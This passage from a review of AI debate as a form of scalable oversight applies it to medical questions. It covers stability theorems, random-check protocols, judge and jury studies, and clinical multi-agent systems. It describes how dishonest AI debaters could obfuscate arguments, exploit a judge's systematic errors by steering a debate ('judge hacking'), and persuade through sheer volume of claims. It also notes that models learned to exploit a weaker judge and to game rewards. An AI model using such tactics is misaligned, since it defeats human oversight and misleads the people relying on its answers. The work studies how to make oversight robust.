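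Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. Let z be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let M be the rule that turns those answers into a conclusion. Now replace z with random answers z′, drawn from any distribution in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every such distribution,

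P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

The definition requires that, for every split the debate might reach, if no sub-claim is wrong more than 1 percent of the time, the conclusion is wrong at most ρ percent of the time. The errors can depend on each other in any way, so the definition covers Bob's statement that exactly one step is false. In that example, each step is wrong 1 percent of the time and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 100.

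Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable case, in which two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works. The majority would disappear only if a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, and the majority always disappears. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

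The original preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one sub-claim given the answers to others, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected version, dated July 2026, defines stability using the separate probability of each sub-claim, as above.

Stability protects honest provers rather than the judge. Without it, an honest Bob can still defeat a false conclusion, but Alice may be unable to win with a true one. However, she needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, and training should push her toward it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues separately require that she know the right answer to every sub-claim that comes up.

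### Checking a part at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li and colleagues, October 2026) simplifies Bob's job further. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left. Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, or even estimate how likely each is to be false.

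Bob does need to know how much each sub-claim matters. He gives each one a weight, chosen so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. If Bob picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights with this smallest sum, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

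Suppose Alice claims that most of the 64 trials favour the drug because 41 do. She is wrong about the majority only if at least 9 of the 41 don't favour it. Bob gives each of the 41 a weight of 1/9, so ρ is 41/9, or about 4.6. If the majority claim is false, checking one of the 41 at random exposes an error at least 22 percent of the time, and ten checks do so at least 92 percent of the time. If she had claimed only 33, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 33.

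When the argument has several levels, the chances of exposing a lie at each level multiply. Suppose a claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 others, and each of those rests on a similar majority. One run has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a lie, so 47 runs are enough for a 95 percent chance. Checking everything would mean judging 9,801 claims. But if every claim had to be true, ρ would be 99 at each level, and a single run might have only a 1 in 9,801 chance of exposing the lie.

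The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but offers stronger guarantees. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result holds on average over many questions, so the debaters could still lie on a small share of them. Li and colleagues' result holds for each question, which matters more to a patient. Under the new protocol, honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which is probably harder to train.

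Li and colleagues also prove that the number of checks can't be much lower. With d levels, any method that treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments to find the flaw reliably. This bound applies to all the debate protocols described so far. They leave open whether another approach could do better, perhaps by making more use of what Bob knows.

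Random checking also helps when the judge makes mistakes, because software picks the trial and a dishonest Bob can't steer the debate to one the judge misreads, as he could in the halving game. Suppose the judge is right 95 percent of the time and the rules count how often Alice loses over many runs. An honest Alice loses about 5 percent of them. If she falsely claims that 41 trials form a majority, she loses about 25 percent, so the judge can tell the difference. With one false step in a chain of 100, a dishonest Alice loses 5.9 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the 5 percent an honest Alice loses through the judge's errors.

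### Does a robust argument need an opponent?

If Bob mostly picks at random, a random-number generator could replace much of what he does. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) investigate whether a judge could check a single AI system without an opponent. They doubt debate's assumptions that the two systems are equally capable and that at least one of them is truthful.

Their answer is yes for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgments or database lookups are wrong. In their most efficient protocol of this kind, the number of lookups the judge must make is roughly proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the share of errors the result can tolerate. A majority of 41 out of 64 trials would still be a majority after 8 errors, so ε is 12.5 percent and the number of lookups would be some multiple of eight. The AI system must also exchange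 messages with the judge to prove that it processed the answers correctly.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, and explain that if a result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. They hope many tasks can be made robust by adding redundancy, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority view. Their method also needs an exact procedure that everyone agrees on from the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice decide how to split each claim as the debate goes on.

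An opponent is still useful in medicine because a random check of the trials on Alice's list can't reveal a trial she left off. It also can't help a judge who reads a badly run trial and doesn't notice the flaws.

### What the theorems leave open

There is little experimental evidence on whether any of this works with real AI systems. In online comments, Irving says that studies since the original obfuscation work have lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. A debate experiment that finds no obfuscation is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has gone away. Irving hopes for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that solutions are also still needed for errors that most human judges share and for debaters who hide information in their sub-claims.

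Researchers also disagree about whether oversight can succeed at all once AI systems are much more capable than people. Irving debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky expects aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, indicated strong disagreement, and the two then discussed scalable oversight in depth.

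The theorems partly support both outlooks on arguments too large to check. Li and colleagues' lower bound is bad news for oversight if the most important claims about a powerful AI system's plans rest on long chains of reasoning, but a small number of human judgments could be enough if those claims rest on plenty of overlapping evidence. Nobody knows which case is more common.

### Two medical literatures

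Medicine has examples of both. A meta-analysis of many trials may give the same answer when any one of them is left out. Reviewers often report this check. A diagnosis may instead depend on a long series of inferences that must all be right. The table applies Li and colleagues' definition to versions of these two examples, and treats a faulty trial in a meta-analysis as if the reviewers had removed it.

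| Claim | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most of 64 trials favour the drug (41 do) | 9 | 4.6 |
| Most of 64 trials favour the drug (33 do) | 1 | 33 |
| Pooled result of 64 trials, unchanged if any one is removed | At least 2 | Up to 32 |
| Pooled result of 64 trials, unchanged if any seven are removed | At least 8 | Up to 8 |
| Diagnosis from 64 inferences, all essential | 1 | 64 |

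The theory applies best to pooled results with a wide margin. A result that survives the removal of any one trial offers only limited reassurance, because two faulty trials might still be enough to change the answer, and a judge might have to check dozens to find one of them. Reviewers could make their results easier to oversee by reporting how many trials would have to be wrong to change the answer. A result that depends entirely on one large trial is also easy to check, since ρ is then 1 and Bob knows where to look.

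When a result lies close to a threshold, even a large literature can give an unstable answer. In Schouten and colleagues' worked example, the 84-year-old woman's risk of 2.2 percent came from only 4 clots. With one clot fewer, it would be 1.7 percent, which is below the threshold for a scan. A debate about whether her risk is above 2 percent could therefore depend on a single patient. A debate about whether it is below 5 percent would be far more stable, but less useful to her doctor.

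The theory covers a long diagnostic chain only if the judge can check every link. A judge can check the five claims behind the decision not to scan her, but if each rested on five more, there would be 25 to check, and with a third level 125. Rejecting such long arguments is partly justified, because small chances of error add up over many links. But the protocols would also reject long chains that are sound, such as one in which a precise laboratory test supports every link. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for exact reasoning and leaving only the uncertain claims to debate. Software could check the arithmetic in the D-dimer case, but no proof checker can confirm that she is not taking blood thinners.

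Sometimes Alice can replace a chain with an argument from the weight of evidence. Suppose 15 findings fit a disease and any 10 would be enough to diagnose it. At least six would have to be wrong to overturn the diagnosis, so ρ is only 2.5. This kind of evidence is awkward for the original game but suits the newer protocols well, though everyone has to accept beforehand that 10 findings are enough.

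The Wells score already has this form. Suppose the woman scores 6, with 3 points from her doctor's opinion and 1.5 each from her fast pulse and recent surgery. The two-level version of the score calls for a scan above 4 points. Removing the doctor's opinion or both of the other findings reverses the decision, but removing only one of those two findings does not. ρ is therefore 2, which is very stable. However, Bob would spend half of his checks on the doctor's opinion, and the judge has no text that could show whether it was right.

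## How well people judge debates on medicine and science

Even when a debate leaves the judge only a small claim to decide, the judge can get it wrong, sometimes for very simple reasons. In one of the informal expert debates from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the layperson who sided with the liar had misunderstood the question, which was whether P and BPP are probably equal. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP is the class it can solve quickly by making random choices, with a small chance of error. The debaters could show the judge a short piece of a definition on Wikipedia, but no page that answered the question. The honest expert could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding with an explanation.

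The same thing could happen with a medical question. A judge might think that a specificity of 35 percent means the test is right 35 percent of the time. Two experts arguing about whether the figure is 35 or 15 percent would have no reason to explain what specificity means.

Irving and Askell expected debate to correct judges' biases if the judges are good enough, and to make those biases worse if they aren't. They called this an intuition and did not know whether people are good enough judges.

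### Judges who already know the AI's answer

In most debate experiments, the judge doesn't know which answer the AI system itself would give, but a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how much this knowledge matters. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, as when a doctor who expects pneumonia notices mainly the findings that fit it. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to evidence against it, as when a doctor who had no opinion until software suggested pneumonia then overlooks a swollen leg that points to a clot.

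In the first study, 192 online workers each answered four two-choice questions: one about surgery, two about law, and one about Lojban, an invented language. The workers guessed, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had picked the questions so that its direct answer was correct for three of each person's four. Before the conversation, half of the workers also read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a debate with one turn per side.

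Talking to the model raised workers' accuracy from about 55 to 71 percent, but accepting its direct answer every time would have given 75 percent. Those who read both arguments scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and those who read them did better on the questions it got wrong. That better performance is the study's most encouraging result, although the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

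People gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in its replies or combined several replies to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives people competently.

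The second study gave people more time and let them consult outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on the same topics over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75 percent of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools. Half of them also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. The list didn't help (73 percent accuracy with it, 74 percent without), perhaps because experts considered only about 40 percent of its suggestions useful.

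Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for most of their correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims behind it. For example, an answer about an operation might describe the anatomy correctly but recommend the wrong procedure. Someone who looks up the anatomy and finds it correct then trusts the recommendation more.

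Ten other people answered the questions using web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. If the ten had been equally skilled, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points in their scores, but the standard deviation was 12. Among the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, it was 4 to 6 points. So some people are probably much better than others at this kind of research, and seeing the AI's answer may cancel out their advantage. Ten people are too few to be sure, and the averages combine questions about surgery with questions about law and Lojban.

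### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges may also have formed opinions about a claim independently of the AI. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. In consultancies, one copy argued for a side chosen at random.

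Carro and colleagues used topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and embryo models grown in a laboratory. None of the topics involved a diagnosis. Each of the 507 participants judged one question. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated it, each taking three turns of at most 100 words, and the judge gave an answer before and after the debate. Some participants discussed the debate in groups, and the researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting.

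| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainstream views (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptics (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptics (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Single judges (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
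| Single judges (Carro and colleagues) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups (Carro and colleagues) | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate raised accuracy in both studies, and consultancy helped only the sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap exists because consultancy lowered their accuracy. In both groups, judges who started with the right answer gave it up about half the time when a consultant argued for a wrong one. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

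The COVID-19 study is a milder test of bias than it sounds, because sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else. A person's general view of the pandemic is evidently a poor predictor of how well they judge a specific claim about masks. The researchers tested claims about climate change only with AI models as judges, so there is no result for people on that topic.

The judges' initial confidence mattered more. Debate corrected 62 percent of those who began with a wrong answer and low confidence, but only 33 percent of those who were wrong and at least 70 percent confident. A physician who is 90 percent sure of a wrong diagnosis is in the same position as the second group.

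Carro and colleagues' result for single judges is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. That is worse than guessing before the debate and not clearly better than guessing afterwards. The consultancy group happened to start 10 points higher than the debate group. With groups this small, the final 9-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

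AI models had mixed results as judges in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and these models probably knew most of the facts already. If so, the results may understate how useful debate is to a model judge that hasn't seen the evidence. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 70 percent of the time after debate, the same as people. Its accuracy was 79 percent when the researchers gave it a human judge's background and beliefs to adopt and shared these with the debaters.

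### What this accuracy would mean for a patient

Suppose 1,000 patients like the 84-year-old woman arrive with a suspected clot in the lung, and 150 of them have one. A judge hears a debate about whether each patient has a clot, and patients the judge clears go home without a scan. The table compares the judges with the D-dimer test at the age-adjusted cut-off, assuming that each judge is equally accurate for patients with and without clots.

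| Basis for the decision | Overall accuracy | Clots missed | Chance of a clot if cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge after debate (Carro and colleagues) | 57.6% | 64 | 11.5% |
| Weighted vote after debate (Carro and colleagues) | 65.3% | 52 | 8.6% |
| Single judge after debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70.1% | 45 | 7.0% |
| Story debates between AI systems (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 18 | 2.3% |
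| D-dimer test | 44% | 4 or 5 | 1.5% |

None of the debates gets the risk below the 2 percent that doctors commonly accept. A judge would have to be right about 90 percent of the time to do that. The D-dimer test gets below 2 percent with an overall accuracy of only 44 percent, because it misses very few clots. Nearly all of its mistakes are in the safer direction, sending about 550 people without clots for a scan.

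Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether debate is safe to use in medicine. A more useful experiment would report separately how often judges accept a dangerous wrong answer and how often they reject a safe right one. Experimenters could also instruct judges to rule out a clot only if the case against it is overwhelming. The judges in these studies had no such instruction. They were also laypeople, and a physician would presumably do better.

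Acting only on confident verdicts helps somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' debates, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. But only 28 percent of judges were that confident, so most patients would still need another way to reach a decision. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident, especially when they stated confidence above 80 percent. The study scored stated confidence on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, barely better than always answering 50 percent, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

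### Persuasion by volume

An AI debater can also produce text faster than a judge can evaluate it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, both tried to change people's views on British political issues. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions.

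The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. On a 100-point scale of agreement, they moved people about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The debaters moved people 8 points, or 10 after they had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

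These conversations were about opinions, and nobody argued the other side, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. They still give a good reason to limit how much a debater can say. The limit has to be the same for both sides, or the debater who says more gains an advantage unrelated to being right. It also has to cover the whole debate, because limiting the length of each turn doesn't limit the total if a debater can take unlimited turns.

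Hackenburg and colleagues changed length and speed together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Speed probably matters less when the judge reads a finished transcript with no time limit. But a doctor who has only a few minutes for the patient's record can't weigh 37 claims, however slowly they arrive.

But a length limit doesn't favour the truth. The restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Short limits can also hurt the honest side. It takes five words to say "the trial proved it safe", and perhaps fifty to explain that the trial excluded patients over 80. Limiting the number of claims may work better than limiting words, since the number of claims was more closely linked to persuasion than the number of words was. Cross-examination avoids much of the problem, because debaters can write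 as much as they need while the judge reads only the step in dispute.

### How a debater can exploit a judge's mistakes

A judge's systematic errors help a dishonest debater much more than random slips do, because the debater can predict them. For example, a judge might always take "statistically significant" to mean "large". Training a debater to win rewards arguments that exploit such errors.

Researchers call this judge hacking. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper discussed by Carro and colleagues, shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, each disputed claim splits into smaller ones, and the debaters influence which claim the judge finally sees. Bob did this when he steered the debate over the count of 64 trials to one trial that the judge would misread.

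Experiments suggest that training with debate can help even when the debaters learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training with debate improved a model's accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them. Carro and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues' *Debate training reduces reward hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which found that models exploited the reward less when trained with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback.

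Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a partial solution. The table assumes that a debate can end at any of 64 claims and that each judge gets 5 percent of such claims wrong. It gives the probability that a majority of the jury is wrong about at least one of the 64, since a dishonest debater could steer the debate to that claim.

| Judges on the jury | Judges make unrelated errors | All judges are wrong about the same 2% of claims |
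| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 3 | 37% | 77% |
| 5 | 7% | 73% |
| 7 | 1% | 73% |

A debater can exploit almost nothing in a panel of seven judges whose errors are unrelated, but if the judges share even a few errors, adding more judges soon stops helping. A jury judging the 84-year-old woman's case might therefore do better with an emergency physician, a radiologist and a statistician than with three emergency physicians.

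### Do juries work in practice?

In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges did best when their votes were combined. A simple majority vote after the debate was right 62.5 percent of the time, and weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3 percent. These percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean that weighting produced only two more correct answers. Both results are probably too high to be explained by guessing, unlike those of single judges.

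A majority vote can't easily make up for weak judges. If each judge is right 57.6 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, it takes about 70 of them to reach the 90 percent accuracy needed to rule out a clot. Irving and Askell pointed out that if judges are right less than half the time, a majority vote lowers accuracy further.

Discussing a debate did not clearly make people better at judging it. People who talked it over in small groups were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. When people each discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could be due to chance.

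Discussion among AI judges could lower their accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave the judges on each panel different starting beliefs, some true and some false. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 18 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. On panels of seven judges from five models, with different personas, judges in the minority moved toward the truth more often than away from it, and discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent. Overall, panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

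These results fit the theory that juries need variety, but they don't cover the worst case, in which debaters look for claims that a particular jury would get wrong. The debaters here had fixed statements to defend, so they couldn't do this.

### Training judges and rephrasing questions

Irving and Askell also proposed selecting and training judges, on the model of superforecasters, amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals. Superforecasters improved with practice and did better still in teams, and even brief training in probability made ordinary forecasters more accurate for a year or more. Similar "superjudges" might exist for debates. Two people in Recchia and colleagues' study scored around 90 percent, which hints that they do, though those two were searching the web, not judging debates. Tests of reasoning may not be enough to find superjudges. In the first of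 those studies, people who were better with numbers answered the questions only slightly more accurately, and one of the other reasoning tests had an even weaker link to accuracy.

Nobody knows whether a person who judges debates well on one subject will also judge them well on another. Developers who want to use debate on questions that nobody can yet answer would need this skill to transfer, because they can only measure it on questions with known answers.

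An easier remedy is to change the question. People often reason better about frequencies than about probabilities, so "how many of 1,000 patients like her have a clot?" may get a more accurate answer than "what is her risk?" Asking in several ways can also expose a misunderstanding like the one in the P and BPP debate. After a debate about the 84-year-old woman, the judge could be asked both whether she can safely go home and how many of 1,000 similar patients would have a clot. A judge who says she can go home but estimates that about 50 would have a clot has misunderstood something, because that is a 5 percent risk, well above the 2 percent limit.

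## Debate and physician review tried on clinical tasks

Researchers use "debate" to mean two things. Irving and colleagues meant a contest that helps a weaker judge notice when an AI system's answer is wrong. In most medical work, several models discuss a question to make their final answer more accurate. A system can become more accurate without making its mistakes easier to notice. Suppose three models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly on their own and 85 percent after a discussion that always ends in agreement. A doctor who sees only the unanimous verdicts can't tell which 15 percent are wrong.

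The models' incentives also differ. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares debate in which each model tries to win with debate in which the models try to agree. It proves that competition alone does not guarantee that debate helps the judge. If debaters can make any statement without penalty, in the worst case their statements carry no information and the judge does no better than without them. Models that try to agree may drop the disagreements that would have changed the judge's mind.

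Competitive debate and debate aimed at agreement were both tested on finding mistakes in AI outputs outside medicine. For four of the six pairs of models, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone, on a measure that heavily penalises missed errors. Debate aimed at agreement helped only when the two models were about equally good. A judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have removed 18 to 77 percent of the errors, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

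### Debaters with separate sources

You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, built a medical debate system that looks for wrong terms in clinical notes, such as "methotrexate" (a drug for cancer and arthritis) where the doctor meant "metformin" (a diabetes drug). It works like this:

1. A model turns the note into three to five search queries.
2. One debater receives five passages from the Mayo Clinic's website, and the other receives five from WebMD, a consumer health site.
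3. Each debater says whether the note contains a wrong term and, if so, what the right one is. If they disagree, each replies once to the other.
4. A judge reads the arguments and up to ten passages from the two sites, but not the note.
5. Fixed rules can overturn the verdict. For example, they dismiss a reported error unless a debater has named both the wrong term and its replacement.

The test used 597 notes, 311 of which contained an error that medical experts had planted. These are the results with GPT-4o in every role and a few worked examples in the prompt:

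| Method | Accuracy | Share of errors found | Share of flagged notes with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model with Mayo Clinic passages | 57.3% | 28.0% | 73.7% |
| One model with WebMD passages | 59.0% | 29.9% | 77.5% |
| Debate without passages | 55.9% | 80.2% | 55.4% |
| BLUEmed | 69.1% | 63.9% | 73.3% |

Labeling every note as wrong would have scored 52 percent, so debate without passages was barely useful. BLUEmed was clearly better, but it still missed about 112 of the 311 errors and flagged about 72 of the 286 correct notes. You et al. suggest using BLUEmed only to select notes for a clinician to review.

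It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from debate, because BLUEmed had both websites, four to six model calls per note and the fixed rules, while each single model had one website and one call. A fairer baseline would give one model both websites, the same rules and several attempts. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 61.5 percent in the same system.

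BLUEmed hides the note from the judge so that the judge won't form its own opinion, not because the note is too long to read. The notes with errors average only 159 tokens, or roughly 120 words, which take about half a minute to read. The paper did not test a judge who could read the note. The note also isn't completely hidden, because the system uses it to search for the passages given to the judge.

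*Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chen, Tsai and Peng, 2025) describes a system that uses debate only when the evidence conflicts. The system searches the web for up to ten articles about a health claim. A model decides whether each relevant article supports the claim (+1) or refutes it (−1), and weights the article from 0 to 6 by how many of six features it has, such as a description of the experiment or a statement of limitations. This is much cruder than a risk-of-bias assessment, because a badly run trial can have all six features. If the weighted average of the verdicts, called the agreement score, is at least 0.7 in either direction, the system accepts the majority verdict. Otherwise two models debate for up to five rounds, and a third judges.

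Suppose eight equally weighted articles support a claim and two refute it. The score is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, so the system holds a debate. It gives both sides the same number of articles, in this case two each, so the judge hears a balanced dispute and doesn't learn that the evidence favored the claim four to one. That ratio is the most important fact when the claim is about what most studies show.

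| Dataset | Claims | Best earlier system | Without debate | With debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciFact | 188 | 87.8 | 85.5 | 83.1 |
| TREC-Health | 113 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| HealthFC | 327 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 82.4 |

The scores are F1, averaged over true and false claims. F1 combines the share of verdicts that are right with the share of cases found. Debate raised the score on two datasets and lowered it on the third. The 0.8-point lead on TREC-Health is about one claim, and the researchers reported the best of three runs for every system. Only the 8-point gain from adding debate on HealthFC is large enough to be persuasive.

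### A simulated panel that has to ask for findings

A doctor making a diagnosis starts with very little information and has to decide what to find out. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, recreated this at Microsoft with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate model, called the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it.

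Microsoft's system has one model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth controls costs, and a fifth checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of care including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

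Across all cases, o3 alone was right 78.6 percent of the time and the panel 81.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But the panel's tests cost $4,735 per case, against $7,850 for o3 alone. The panel also made most weaker models significantly more accurate. Running several panels and having another panel choose among their answers raised accuracy to 85.5 percent.

Twenty-one doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases and were right 19.9 percent of the time, taking 11.8 minutes per case. They were generalists facing cases that journal editors had chosen for their difficulty, and they could not search the internet or ask a colleague. They never saw the AI's answers, so the result doesn't measure how well doctors would catch its mistakes.

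### When agreement stops being a warning sign

One simple way to find doubtful answers is to ask several models and send a doctor the cases where they disagree. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, found that disagreement loses most of its value as a sign of doubtful answers if the models talk to each other first.

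In one experiment, three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, separately answered multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each copy then read a summary of all three analyses and voted again. Across 1,272 questions, the copies agreed unanimously on 56 to 90 percent of first votes, depending on the model, and on 84 to 97 percent of second votes, but their unanimous answers were less accurate the second time.

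The researchers used AUROC to measure how well disagreement identifies wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Model | AUROC before consultation | AUROC after | Accuracy with consultation | Accuracy with five independent answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
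| Qwen3-32B | 69.2 | 54.3 | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67.8 | 57.3 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 57.2 | 67.1% | 71.5% |

Suppose a doctor has time to check 200 of 1,000 answers from Qwen3-32B and picks those with the least agreement among the votes. About 82 errors remain among the other 800 if the doctor uses the votes from before consultation, and about 124 if the doctor uses the votes from afterwards. If the doctor picked at random, the expected number would be 134.

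The signal disappears because models switch to the majority's answer almost regardless of which answer is right. On questions that started with a two-to-one split, the model in the minority switched 59 to 72 percent of the time when its own answer was correct, and 63 to 78 percent of the time when it was wrong. In a simulation where only models with wrong answers switched, the votes became just as unanimous but kept most of their value as a warning.

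Using three different models didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting them read each other's full analyses. The simplest remedy is to record the votes before the discussion and show them to the doctor. This also saves money, because the system can skip the discussion when the first votes agree. When it did so, accuracy stayed within 0.4 points and the number of model calls fell from nine to between 4.5 and 7.

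### Do the gains survive equal computation?

A debate uses several model calls, so it should be compared with one model given as many attempts. The last two columns of the table above come close to this comparison. For each model, combining the five independent answers by a vote was 1 to 4 points more accurate than consultation, although the difference for Llama-3.3-70B could be due to chance. Consultation also used 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, the two methods were about equally accurate, but consultation used roughly twice as many tokens.

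BLUEmed and the misinformation system have no such comparison. Microsoft's best result combines several panels, but its baseline is a single run of o3 with a minimal prompt. Outside medicine, Chen, Niu and colleagues found that debate can beat one model with the same token budget if the debaters cooperate, each supplying evidence the other has missed and conceding correct points.

Computation is cheap compared with medical care, at about 15 cents per case by Nori and colleagues' estimate, so a hospital might gladly pay for a debate that improved accuracy by a few points. Comparing debate with several separate attempts still matters, because it shows whether the debate itself causes the improvement. So far, the evidence from medicine mostly suggests that the improvement comes from trying several times.

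### What reviewing doctors catch and miss

No doctor judged the debates in these systems. Studies of physician review usually test something closer to open consultancy, in which one AI system gives the answer it ranks as most likely and the doctor accepts or changes it.

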